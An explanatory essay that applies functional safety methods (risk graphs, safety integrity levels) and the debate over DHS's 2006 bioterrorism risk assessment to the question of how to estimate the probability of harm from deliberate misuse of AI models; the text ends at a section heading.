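# Estimating the probability of harm from AI misuse when it depends on what attackers choose to do

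## How functional safety turns frequency and severity into a target

AI misuse is the use of an AI model by someone who means to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Deciding how much protection a model needs is easier if we know how likely such harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers have asked the same questions about chemical plants and railways for decades. Their discipline, functional safety, makes protective functions reliable enough for the risk they control, and its methods produce a definite target, usually a number. Those methods depend on knowing how often things go wrong, which is hard to estimate for misuse because it depends on what attackers choose to do.

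A relief valve on a vessel of toxic gas can stick open and let the gas escape. This happens because a part breaks, and valves of that kind break often enough for engineers to have figures on it. Baybutt, in *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, puts the frequency of the event at about once in a hundred years.

Suppose someone asks an AI model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. The model gives a correct and useful answer, and the person uses it to lock the hospital out of its own records. The model worked as its developer designed it, so a table of component failures doesn't help estimate how often this will happen. The frequency depends on how many people would try, how much the model helps them, and what other obstacles they face.

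### Risk and the standard

In functional safety, risk combines how often harm happens with how severe it is. In the simplest form:

risk = frequency × severity

An event that kills one person every hundred years and an event that kills ten people every thousand years carry the same risk, 0.01 deaths per year. Ideally, engineers would calculate the expected loss, which is the sum of the losses from every possible outcome, each weighted by its probability. According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, this is often hard or impossible, so engineers use the worst case as a conservative estimate.

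The main functional safety standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508. Other committees have derived versions for particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. IEC 61508 provides a framework and example methods, including the risk graph, for working out how reliable a protective function has to be, but it does not set the required reliability itself.

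### The risk graph

A risk graph is a decision tree. A team rates one hazardous event on four parameters and follows the matching branches to find how reliable the protective function must be. A typical protective function consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve that bring the process to a safe state. The method dates back to a 1994 German standard. In *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, Torres-Echeverria describes the version for process plants and gives an example of the numbers it can use.

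The consequence parameter, C, is the expected number of deaths if the event happens while people are there. To estimate C, the team multiplies the number of people by their vulnerability, the chance that each of them dies. In the example, vulnerability is 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material, 0.1 for a large one, 0.5 if the material is also highly toxic or likely to catch fire, and 1 for a rupture or explosion. C has four levels, from minor injury to more than one expected death.

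Exposure, F, is the fraction of time that people spend in the danger zone. It has only two levels, separated at 10%.

The possibility of avoidance, P, describes whether people could still get away after the protection has failed. The team may choose the favourable level only if something alerts the operator to the failure, there is a separate way to shut the process down or escape, and the operator has more than an hour, or at least clearly enough time, to act.

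The remaining parameter is the demand rate, W, which is how often per year the dangerous situation would arise, from any failure, if the protective function did not exist. W is hard to estimate. In *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511*, Wass (2004) describes teams that already have a particular automatic shutdown in mind and struggle to picture the plant without it. They also treat design features as independent of each other when they are not really, and so underestimate the frequency. Wass warns that a team without an experienced risk assessor cannot realistically estimate frequencies lower than his category of once in 3 to 33 years.

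The branches for C, F and P lead to a row of the graph, and W selects one of three columns. Each step down in W lowers the requirement by one level. In the example numbers, adjacent columns differ by a factor of ten in demand rate, so an event ten times rarer needs protection one level weaker.

Much of the result therefore depends on W, and Baybutt criticises the standard graph for this. W combines the frequency of the initial failure with the chance that other layers of protection also fail. Both vary by many factors of ten, whereas F and P can each change the risk by a factor of ten at most. He also objects that the German standard calls W a probability when it is a frequency. That confusion does real damage when people argue about the "probability" of an attack.

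### Calibration against a tolerable risk

Levels such as "rare" or "frequent" have no fixed meaning until somebody assigns numbers to them, which is called calibration. Calibration requires a tolerable risk, the amount of risk that an organisation will accept from the hazard. Torres-Echeverria stresses that each organisation must set this for itself. The risk graph in Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Examples of methods for the determination of safety integrity levels* (2010), is labelled "illustrates general principles only", so a plant that copied it unchanged would be using a tolerable risk that nobody had chosen.

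Wass derives a target frequency for a single accident scenario from figures of the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator. The regulator places the edge of what is unacceptable at one accident that kills 50 people every 5,000 years from one industrial activity, and considers a frequency a hundred times lower broadly acceptable. Wass aims for the middle, which is once every 50,000 years. On the regulator's scale, accidents that kill fewer people may happen proportionately more often, so a single death is tolerable once every 1,000 years across the whole site. Wass then assumes that a typical site has 100 scenarios that could each kill one person, so each may do so once every 100,000 years, or 0.00001 times a year.

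The first half of this derivation comes from public policy, but the second half is a guess about the site. If a site has only ten such scenarios, the tolerable frequency for each is ten times higher.

### From a demand rate to a safety integrity level

The graph outputs a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands for the reliability of a protective function. For functions that a plant uses only occasionally, each band is a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed. The inverse of that probability is the risk reduction factor. For example, a function that fails one time in a hundred makes the accident a hundred times rarer, which is a risk reduction factor of 100.

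| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For functions in constant use, the limit is instead on dangerous failures per hour. IEC does not allow anyone to claim a failure probability below 0.00001 for a single system, because it holds that complex equipment cannot currently do better. For the worst combinations of parameters, the graph therefore gives no SIL and indicates that one protective function is not enough.

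Wass finds the required probability of failure with a single division:

required probability of failure = tolerable frequency ÷ (W × F × P)

Here F is the probability that someone is present and P is the probability that the person fails to escape. In an invented example, a vessel can burst if its pressure control fails, and experience at the plant suggests one such failure in 20 years, so W is 0.05 per year. One operator works near the vessel for less than a tenth of the time, for which Wass uses an F of 0.1. A burst gives no warning, so P is 1. Without protection, the vessel would kill someone 0.05 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 per year. Dividing 0.00001 by 0.005 gives 0.002, so the protective function may fail at most one time in 500, which corresponds to SIL 2.

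If the pressure control failed every two years, the required reduction would be a factor of 5,000, which is SIL 3. If the site had ten lethal scenarios instead of a hundred, the required reduction would be a factor of 50, which is SIL 1. An error of a factor of two in the demand rate usually doesn't change the level, but an error of a factor of ten changes it by one.

Meeting the target may not satisfy a regulator, who can still ask why the plant did not install something better. Wass answers by comparing the cost of a better system with the value of the deaths it would prevent. Over a plant life of twenty years, a residual risk of 0.00001 deaths per year comes to 0.0002 deaths. The British regulator valued preventing a death at £1 million or more, and at £10 million for high-hazard processes. At the higher figure, it would be reasonable to spend about £2,000 on removing most of the remaining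 risk, which is very little for an industrial shutdown system.

Functional safety has more data than AI safety, but its estimates are still inexact. Layer of protection analysis, a related method, multiplies frequencies and probabilities much as the example does. Torres-Echeverria reports De Salis's warning that the inputs to this method may be educated guesses, and that the result can seem accurate when it is good only to an order of magnitude. This imprecision is acceptable in functional safety because each target spans a factor of ten.

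### Random failures and systematic faults

Once engineers have a target, they have to show that their design meets it. How they do so depends on the kind of failure.

Random hardware failures come from causes such as wear and corrosion. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but the average rate over many similar valves is fairly steady. Suppose a valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour, and a technician tests it every T hours. A fault that arises at a random moment stays undiscovered for T/2 hours on average, so the probability that the valve has already failed when it is needed is roughly λT/2.

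The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, applies the fuller version of this formula to a pressure protection system. Three sensors, two of which must agree, feed a controller that closes two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. Each valve assembly has 2.1 hidden failures per million hours and is tested once a year, which by the rough formula gives a failure probability of about 0.009. If the valves failed independently, both would be out of action only about one time in ten thousand. But the Association assumes that one failure in ten has a common cause that disables both valves, which raises the pair's failure probability to about 0.001. The sensors add a little to this and the controller almost nothing. The whole system has a failure probability of 0.00129, which means it reduces risk by a factor of 777.

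That would be enough for the vessel above, which needs a risk reduction of 500. But the Association then makes less optimistic assumptions, including that the yearly test reveals only 85% of the hidden faults in the valves, and the risk reduction drops to 295. The system is still within SIL 2, so an engineer who looked only at the band would miss that it was no longer good enough for the vessel.

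Systematic faults are mistakes people build in, such as a wrong specification, a programming error, or a maintenance instruction with a missing step. Software does not wear out. A program with a bug fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, and a thousand copies fail in the same way, so an engineer learns little by counting failures across many copies. IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified" and instead relies on rigorous development, with requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults drawn from practical experience in industry. A developer who meets all of these requirements may claim that the function achieves its target failure probability.

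A SIL 2 claim for software is thus mostly a claim about how carefully people made it, even though it carries the same number as a SIL 2 claim for a valve. Engineers have long practised functional safety without counting an important class of failures.

### What the standard requires on malevolent action

IEC requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they identify hazards and assess risk. A clause reproduced in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* recommends a separate analysis of security threats when such an action is reasonably foreseeable. The standard does not cover precautions against these actions, and IEC refers readers to other standards for them.

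A third edition is on its way, and it will not change this much. The scope published by IEC (2026) again limits the binding requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis. Voting is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. For Part 5, which contains the risk graph, IEC lists no significant changes beyond updated references and alignment with the other parts. The new edition addresses AI, but IEC's committee draft (2025) treats it as a class of software inside a safety-related system. The malevolent person in these texts is someone who interferes with a plant or its protection, rather than someone who uses a properly working model to do harm.

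### What the method needs from the world

The calculation for the vessel works only because its demand rate has certain properties.

The rate has to be stable, so that the last twenty years are a fair guide to the next twenty. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a reactor that, on past experience, overheats no more than once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, the existing safety analysis may no longer be valid. In its code of practice on safety and security, the British-based Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) lists the "static nature of safety analysis" among the difficulties of bringing the two fields together.

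The frequency of the initial failure also has to be observable. Plants can record their failures and industries can pool the records, so Baybutt can offer tables that assign a frequency to each type of initial failure, from once a year down to once in 100,000 years. An analyst can look the event up instead of having to imagine it. Even with these records, some practitioners doubt that analysts can identify frequencies of once in 1,000 years or lower.

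The demand rate also has to be independent of the protection. In Wass's division, W stays fixed while the engineer chooses how reliable the protective function should be. Runaway pressure does not become more frequent because the shutdown system is weak, or move to an unprotected vessel because the system is good. Making the function ten times more reliable therefore makes the accident ten times rarer, but this need not hold when attackers adapt.

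## Why an attacker's choice does not behave like a failure rate

The rate of deliberate attacks, unlike the vessel's demand rate, can change as soon as protection improves, because attackers can notice the improvement and change their plans. Specialists in terrorism risk argued about this between 2006 and 2011, after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) borrowed a method from reactor safety to rank the dangers of biological weapons.

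Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give a formula that is common in this field:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success, given an attack × consequence

The formula has the same structure as the calculation for the vessel, with the probability of attack in place of the demand rate and the probability of success in place of the protective function's probability of failure. To estimate the benefit of better protection, an analyst lowers the probability of success and recalculates. The dispute is about whether the probability of attack stays the same when protection improves.

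### When attackers adapt and when they do not

The case against a fixed rate has three premises: attackers gather information, choose among several options, and respond to defences. Each premise is true of only some attackers.

An attacker can research a target before choosing a plan, by watching a building, probing a computer network or reading what the defender has published. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, see this as a basic difference between attackers and earthquakes or reactor faults. Whether the defender can predict the choice depends on what the attacker could learn. Suppose plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. If research could only change the attacker's estimate to 25% or 35% for A, and to 40% or 80% for B, B remains the better plan whatever the attacker learns, and the defender can predict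 the choice. If research could reveal for certain whether B will work, the attacker would choose B only if it will work, so the defender can't predict the choice without knowing the result.

Some attackers have little choice of target or method. Someone who wants revenge on a particular hospital will not attack a different one because its records are easier to reach, and a person with a single skill may have only one workable plan. Organised groups are more flexible. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that terrorists adapt their means and pick targets where they are likely to get the consequences they want.

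Attackers can respond to a defence only if they know about it. Ezell and colleagues cite an analysis predicting that countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from firing the missiles at airliners. But they consider it nearly impossible to find out whether a terrorist group knows about a particular defence or has changed its plans because of it. A defence that stays secret will neither deter attackers nor push them towards other targets.

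When all three premises hold, the probability of an attack on one target depends on how well that target is protected, how well the alternatives are protected, and how much damage the attacker expects from each. A rate taken from past attacks then reflects how well targets were protected at the time. It may predict next year's rate well enough if nothing changes, but it is a poor guide to what a new safeguard would achieve.

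Large numbers of attackers can still produce a steady rate. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of attempting some crime in a given year, they will make ten attempts on average, and between 4 and 16 in nearly every year, even though nobody can say who will act. A bank could plan around that rate much as a plant plans around the failure rate of its valves. The rate stops being steady if something affects all 1,000 people at once, such as a new tool or a widely reported success, just as a common cause can disable both valves in a pressure system. Even if the total stays steady, all the attempts could move to a new target in the same year. The gravest attacks are too few to average over. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) remark in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that bioterrorist attacks have fortunately been too infrequent to provide much data.

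### Protecting one of two targets

An invented example shows how much the answer can depend on switching. Criminals attempt one attack every ten years on average, a rate of 0.1 per year. In the past, 80% of attempts were on target A and 20% on target B. Half of all attempts succeed at either target, and a success costs £100 million at A and £90 million at B. The expected loss is

0.1 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 90) = £4.9 million per year.

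The owner of both targets now protects A so well that only 5% of attempts there succeed, a risk reduction factor of ten. If the attack probabilities stay fixed, the expected loss falls to

0.1 × (0.8 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 90) = £1.3 million per year.

With the protection in place, an attempt on A does £5 million of damage on average, but an attempt on B still does £45 million. If everyone who would have attacked A attacks B instead, the expected loss is 0.1 × 45 = £4.5 million per year, so the protection has removed very little of the risk.

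| What the people who would have attacked A do | Expected loss per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Still attack A | £1.3 million | 73% |
| Half still attack A, half switch to B | £2.9 million | 41% |
| All switch to B | £4.5 million | 8% |
| All give up | £0.9 million | 82% |

Analysts call the movement from A to B displacement. The last row shows deterrence, which makes the protection worth more than the fixed-rate calculation suggests. A fixed rate can therefore overstate or understate the protection's value, and the size of the error depends on behaviour the calculation leaves out. The same problem arises when an AI developer makes its model refuse a certain kind of request. The people refused may turn to a less guarded model, carry on without AI or give up, and the developer can't tell which from a count of refusals.

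### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regularly assess the threat of biological weapons. For the first assessment, completed in 2006, DHS hired Battelle, a research contractor, to rank 28 biological agents by risk. Battelle used an event tree, a diagram in which each event splits into branches and each branch has a probability. The tree had 17 events, beginning with how often each of four kinds of group would start an attack. It continued through the group's choices and the chances that the authorities would intercept the attack, and ended with whether anyone detected it. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gave the probability of that scenario, and separate models estimated how many people it would harm.

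Event trees of this kind come from the study of accidents at nuclear power plants. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Battelle's Richard Denning described transferring the method from reactors to terrorism as "in general straightforward". His team used international historical data and intelligence to estimate how often groups start attacks, and relied largely on expert judgement for the probabilities of the groups' choices.

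DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total. The shares would be the same if every kind of attack were ten times rarer than Battelle assumed, so the overall attack rate did not affect the ranking, but the probabilities assigned to the terrorists' choices did, and these drew the main criticism.

A National Research Council committee, which reviewed the assessment at DHS's request, objected that Battelle had modelled deliberate decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on the consequences. The committee wanted the probability of a terrorist's choice to be an output of the analysis instead of an input. In its January 2008 draft, the committee also advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

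Parnell and colleagues, five members of the committee, illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September. They argued that experts would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the choice of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But although dividing the possible attacks into more branches makes each branch less probable, the analyst adds the branches up at the end, so the total risk does not shrink.

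The committee makes a better point about consequences, which is that the probability of an attack rises with the harm it would do. Suppose a group has ten possible attacks, of which one would kill 1,000 people and the others 10 each. An expert who thinks all ten are equally likely will expect 109 deaths. But a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and knows which attack would do it, will choose the one that kills 1,000. The expert's estimate is too low by a factor of about nine because it treats the choice of attack as unrelated to its consequences.

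### The department's reply

In a long technical review of the draft, DHS (2008) rejected the charge that it had ignored the terrorists' ability to reason, because the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions. When DHS explained this at a meeting in February 2007, committee member Stephen Pollock agreed that an analyst could account for an adversary's reasoning in a single probability.

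Battelle's slides partly support DHS. They describe comparing targets in pairs on attributes that included the potential for large consequences, so rough impressions of the damage influenced the probabilities, but the results of the detailed consequence models did not determine them. The committee seems to have softened its criticism. Its draft, as DHS quotes it, said that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", while the published chapter says that it "does not properly model intelligent adversaries". The published chapter still describes the probabilities as independent of the consequences.

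DHS also objected to the committee's alternative models, which assumed that terrorists pick whichever attack does the most damage. It said that terrorists would have nothing like its own consequence models, and that even the US government could not always predict the effects of such an attack. Terrorists choose based on the damage they think they will cause, so a model of their choices would need data on their beliefs, which DHS said did not exist.

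In an interim report, the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete". It said its final verdict was harsher because it had not seen the full assessment until later. DHS replied that it had sent copies to the committee's chair and another key member about three months before the interim report. DHS also pointed to a simpler analysis it had run in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities from the event tree. That is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree, but both analyses could have missed the same changes in terrorists' behaviour.

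To support its case, DHS commissioned a technical note from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees and similar probabilistic tools are useful for terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using them alone and wanted other methods added. The seven answered about the method in general and were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment. The poll is therefore evidence against banning event trees, but not an assessment of how Battelle used them.

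### Whose information the probability describes

The argument continued in the journals, largely between the same people. Ezell and von Winterfeldt developed their note into the 2010 paper with Steven Bennett, who had managed the DHS assessment. Gerald Brown, who wrote the 2011 reply with Cox, had served on the committee.

Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, but argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows and assumes. An analyst can estimate the probability of attack given today's defences, and estimate it again when the defences change. They see no fundamental difference between this and estimating the probability of a natural hazard or an engineering failure. They also suggest showing decision-makers the new estimate beside the original one, because the terrorists may not have noticed the change.

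This answer works for the two targets above, as long as the analyst asks how attackers will respond before deciding what to protect. An event tree with separate probabilities for each possible defence would show the loss moving to B. But the analyst cannot get those probabilities from the record of past attacks when the defence has never existed.

Brown and Cox also point out that a defender's probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and still differ from those the attacker acts on. Their example uses the plans A and B described earlier, which have a 30% and a 60% chance of success. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. Since B is more likely to succeed, the defender expects the attacker to choose it and defends only against that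 plan.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses it. If it won't, the attacker turns to A, which then succeeds 30% of the time. Defending heavily against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's figures of 30% and 60% were correct, but they led to the worse decision because the defender ignored what the attacker would learn.

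Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can check both plans, and who uses A if both would work. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

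A defender who doesn't know which row applies has no single correct probability to use. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means defending lightly against both plans. This leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can learn nothing useful, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker can check both plans.

A successful attack is more likely when the attacker can check both plans (72%) than when the attacker can learn nothing useful (60%). An attacker who can check both plans finds 28% of the time that neither will work and does not attack, but every attack that does take place succeeds. The paper is wrong on this detail, as it describes the defender's risk as lowest when the attacker can check both plans.

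In the example, probabilities would still help a defender who knew what the attacker could investigate. That defender would calculate a 60% chance of plan B and a 40% chance of plan A, and would choose correctly. Brown and Cox say that analysts can and should model what attackers may learn. They criticize analysts who skip that step and ask experts directly how likely each attack is.

Some of the other examples apply only if the attacker has read the defender's analysis. If the attacker then avoids the plans ranked as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. Even a random ranking comes true if the attacker is unsure what will work and copies the defender's top choice. The 2006 assessment was classified, so this was less of a worry for DHS than it would be for an organisation that publishes its estimates.

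### What past success rates conceal

Observed success rates have a similar weakness, because they depend on who attacked and when. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is above some threshold. The same defence will look weaker against a patient attacker who waits for a nearly certain opportunity than against a hasty one who accepts worse odds.

They also invent a record of about 2,000 attacks. Attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11% of the time, so type A seems to need the attention. The record looks different once the attackers are separated by skill:

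| Attackers | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

Type B is easier for both groups. Type A looked easier only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. If the defender strengthens protection against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst should not trust it much, but the ordinary attackers show the same pattern over 1,100 attacks.

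### Attacker-defender models

In an attacker-defender model, the analyst works out the attacker's choice from the attacker's goals and options. The defender chooses a defence first, then the attacker sees it and picks the best remaining attack. The defender anticipates this, so they choose the defence for which the attacker's best attack does the least damage.

Suppose the owner of the two targets could spend the same money on weaker protection for both, which would reduce the chance of success to 20% at each. The expected damage from one attempt is then:

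| Defence | Attempt on A | Attempt on B | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A | £5 million | £45 million | B, £45 million |
| Protect B | £50 million | £4.5 million | A, £50 million |
| Protect both | £20 million | £18 million | A, £20 million |

Under the model, the best choice is to protect both, which limits the loss to £2 million per year at one attempt every ten years. With the old 80:20 split, the analyst would have preferred to protect A alone, because the expected loss would have been £1.3 million, compared with £1.96 million for protecting both.

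The National Research Council published a version with a third stage, in which the defender limits the damage after the attack. If d is the defence, a the attack and m the response, the defender solves

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

In the inner minimum, the defender responds as well as possible using only resources bought in advance. For example, a vaccine can save people after an attack only if the government stockpiled it beforehand. The model includes only the defences and attacks that each side's money and technology allow.

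The committee offered two other approaches. One converts the event tree into a decision tree in which the terrorists always choose the branch with the greatest expected damage. The other is a game-theoretic model that treats the consequences as random. Ezell and colleagues point out that analysts could also reverse the committee's decision tree by treating the defender's moves as choices and the attacker's moves as uncertain events that depend on the defender's. They do not regard any of these approaches as the correct one.

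### What these models need to know

An attacker-defender model replaces the probability of each attack with assumptions about attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, and those assumptions can be just as uncertain as the probability.

The committee's models assume that attackers want to maximise the harm that the defender wants to minimise. As evidence, the committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual, but it conceded that other terrorists may have different priorities. It argued that an error in this assumption would favour the defender, because attackers with another aim will do less than the maximum damage. That is true for any given defence, but the model may still recommend the wrong one. If the criminals in the example care only about A and will never switch, protecting A alone leaves a loss of £0.5 million per year, and protecting both leaves £2 million.

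The models also assume that attackers see the defences and judge the damage correctly. The committee justified the first assumption by considering only investments so large that attackers could not miss them. DHS's objection that terrorists act on perceived consequences applies to the second. An attacker who misjudges the options may choose a less harmful attack than the model predicts, so a defender who plans for the worst case may spend money on preventing attacks that nobody would choose. The committee accepted that its three-stage model was very conservative and considered this good management.

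A model can only include attacks that somebody has listed. The committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win with the attackers' resources and information. This can reveal options and habits of thought that the defenders had overlooked, but it is not a method for deciding how to divide money among different defences.

Finally, the models do not estimate how often anyone attacks. The committee advised DHS to remove the frequency of attack from the event tree, and its own decision tree starts from a group that has already decided to attack. The result is a conditional risk, the expected harm if an attack is attempted. That is enough to compare two defences against the same attackers, but the vessel calculation also requires the number of attempts per year.

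## Whether a numerical probability of deliberate misuse means anything

Suppose an analyst needs an annual probability rather than a conditional risk, and estimates a 1% chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. Unlike an estimate of how often a valve fails, this figure can't be checked against a long record of past events. Some specialists conclude that such figures are worthless, while others think decision-makers cannot avoid them. They disagree partly because "1% a year" can mean several different things.

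### Three meanings of "1% a year"

A 1% annual probability of an attack could be a long-run frequency, meaning that an attack would happen in about one of every hundred similar years. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) illustrates this with a coin flipped until the share of heads settles near 50%. If a claim about a frequency is false, enough further observations will show it.

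But somebody has to decide which years are similar. Downes and Hobbs quote three risk researchers, Terje Aven, Ortwin Renn and Eugene Rosa, who argue that there are many ways to do this and no objective one. For biological attacks, the list could start in 1945, with modern genetic engineering, or with the first AI model that could help. Displacement can also make a past frequency outdated. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations.

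The figure could instead be a degree of belief, which describes how confident a particular person is. Someone with a degree of belief of 1% considers the attack as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn of 100. Another person with different knowledge may reasonably say 3%, and neither number is the correct one. A degree of belief can still be faulty if it is inconsistent with the person's other beliefs. Anyone who gives 1% to a biological attack by anybody and 2% to one by a lone attacker has made a mistake, whatever happens later, because the first includes the second. A forecaster can also be badly calibrated, but finding this out takes many forecasts, so a single attack would not refute an estimate of 1%.

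Finally, the figure could summarise the assumptions of a model, whether or not the analyst believes the result. The political scientist John Mueller, who thinks people exaggerate the danger of nuclear terrorism, imagined a group that has to get past 20 barriers to build and detonate a bomb. If the group has a one-in-two chance at each barrier, it succeeds about one time in a million. With a one-in-three chance, it succeeds about one time in 3.5 billion. Few experts could say which chance is more realistic, yet the results differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Such a figure is wrong if the arithmetic is wrong or an assumption is false, and researchers can test some of the assumptions separately.

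### Nine orders of magnitude

Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the annual probability of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two, a difference of nine orders of magnitude. Mueller's calculation is at the low end, while Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, is at the high end, having judged an attack "more likely than not".

However, the two figures measure different things. Allison's is a 50% chance over the following decade, or about 7% a year at a constant rate. Mueller's is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so converting it to an annual probability requires the number of attempts per year. With 100 attempts a year, the two estimates would still differ by a factor of about two million, which is a large disagreement but smaller than the nine orders of magnitude between the original figures.

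Downes and Hobbs also examine a model by Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, which gives a 29% chance of an attack within a decade. Bunn assumed about a 30% chance each year that a terrorist group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market, and a 20% chance that an attempt would succeed. His evidence was that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both tried, without success. He acknowledged that this was very little evidence.

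An analyst forms a degree of belief about an unfamiliar event by comparing it with events whose frequencies are known. Downes and Hobbs say that a good analyst needs knowledge of the subject and skill in expressing beliefs as consistent probabilities. Training can improve the skill, but if nothing similar has a known frequency, no analyst, however expert, can have the relevant knowledge. Downes and Hobbs call this lack of knowledge the knowledge gap. They call a risk with a very large gap a "virtual risk", a term from the risk scholar John Adams, and argue that nobody can meaningfully put a number on one. Their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens. Even with a complete catalogue of habitable planets, we would not know whether anyone lives on them or wishes us harm.

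Downes and Hobbs put nuclear terrorism in the same category, which seems too strong. Analysts know of some thefts of nuclear material and of two groups that wanted a bomb, and they know a fair amount about smuggling. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Likely Is Nuclear Terrorism?* (2012) makes this point about the individual steps but agrees that no data exist to test a model of the whole process. Without such data, it is nearly impossible to decide between Allison's and Mueller's estimates. Downes and Hobbs also don't say how large a knowledge gap must be before a number loses its meaning. Their argument shows that the estimates have little evidence behind them, but even a poorly supported estimate has meaning as a statement of what someone believes.

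They would still use models. They recommend that groups of experts work through the same model, each with their own numbers, to find out where they disagree. Allison and Mueller, for instance, might discover that they differ mainly over how many groups would attempt an attack, and researchers could then study that question. The output would then be a summary of assumptions, and it would matter less whether anyone believed it.

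### What a quiet decade shows

Waiting to see whether attacks happen is a slow way to find out which of two estimates is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack at 0.1% a year, and another puts it at 1%. If the chance is the same every year and the years are independent, the probability of ten years without an attack is about 99% (0.999¹⁰) under the first estimate and about 90% (0.99¹⁰) under the second.

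| Probability of an attack per year | Probability of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 3% | 74% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

A quiet decade is strong evidence against an annual probability of 50%, and some evidence against 10%, but it hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. An observer who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right would end the decade 52% confident in the first and 48% in the second. That observer would need about 325 quiet years to become 95% confident in the first expert.

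One attack would be much more informative. The second expert gave a 10% chance to at least one attack in the decade and the first gave only 1%, so the observer would become about 91% confident in the second. But this evidence would come too late for the estimate to help prevent that attack, which was its purpose.

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied whether models could predict catastrophic terrorist attacks. Its report *Rare Events* (2009) concluded that there is no way to validate a predictive model of events that have never occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

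An observer who starts with no opinion does no better. JASON mentions a standard formula for this case: if someone has drawn N white balls from an urn and knows nothing else about its contents, the chance that the next ball is white is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If each year without an attack counts as a white ball, ten such years give an 8% chance of an attack in the eleventh year and a 48% chance of at least one in the next ten years. If the whole decade counts as one white ball, the chance for the next decade is 33%. The two estimates for the next decade differ only because the unit of time changed. With so few data, the starting assumptions largely determine the answer.

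If attackers gain access to much better AI models halfway through the decade, an absence of attacks in the first five years is even weaker evidence about the next five.

### Looking back at the Lugar survey

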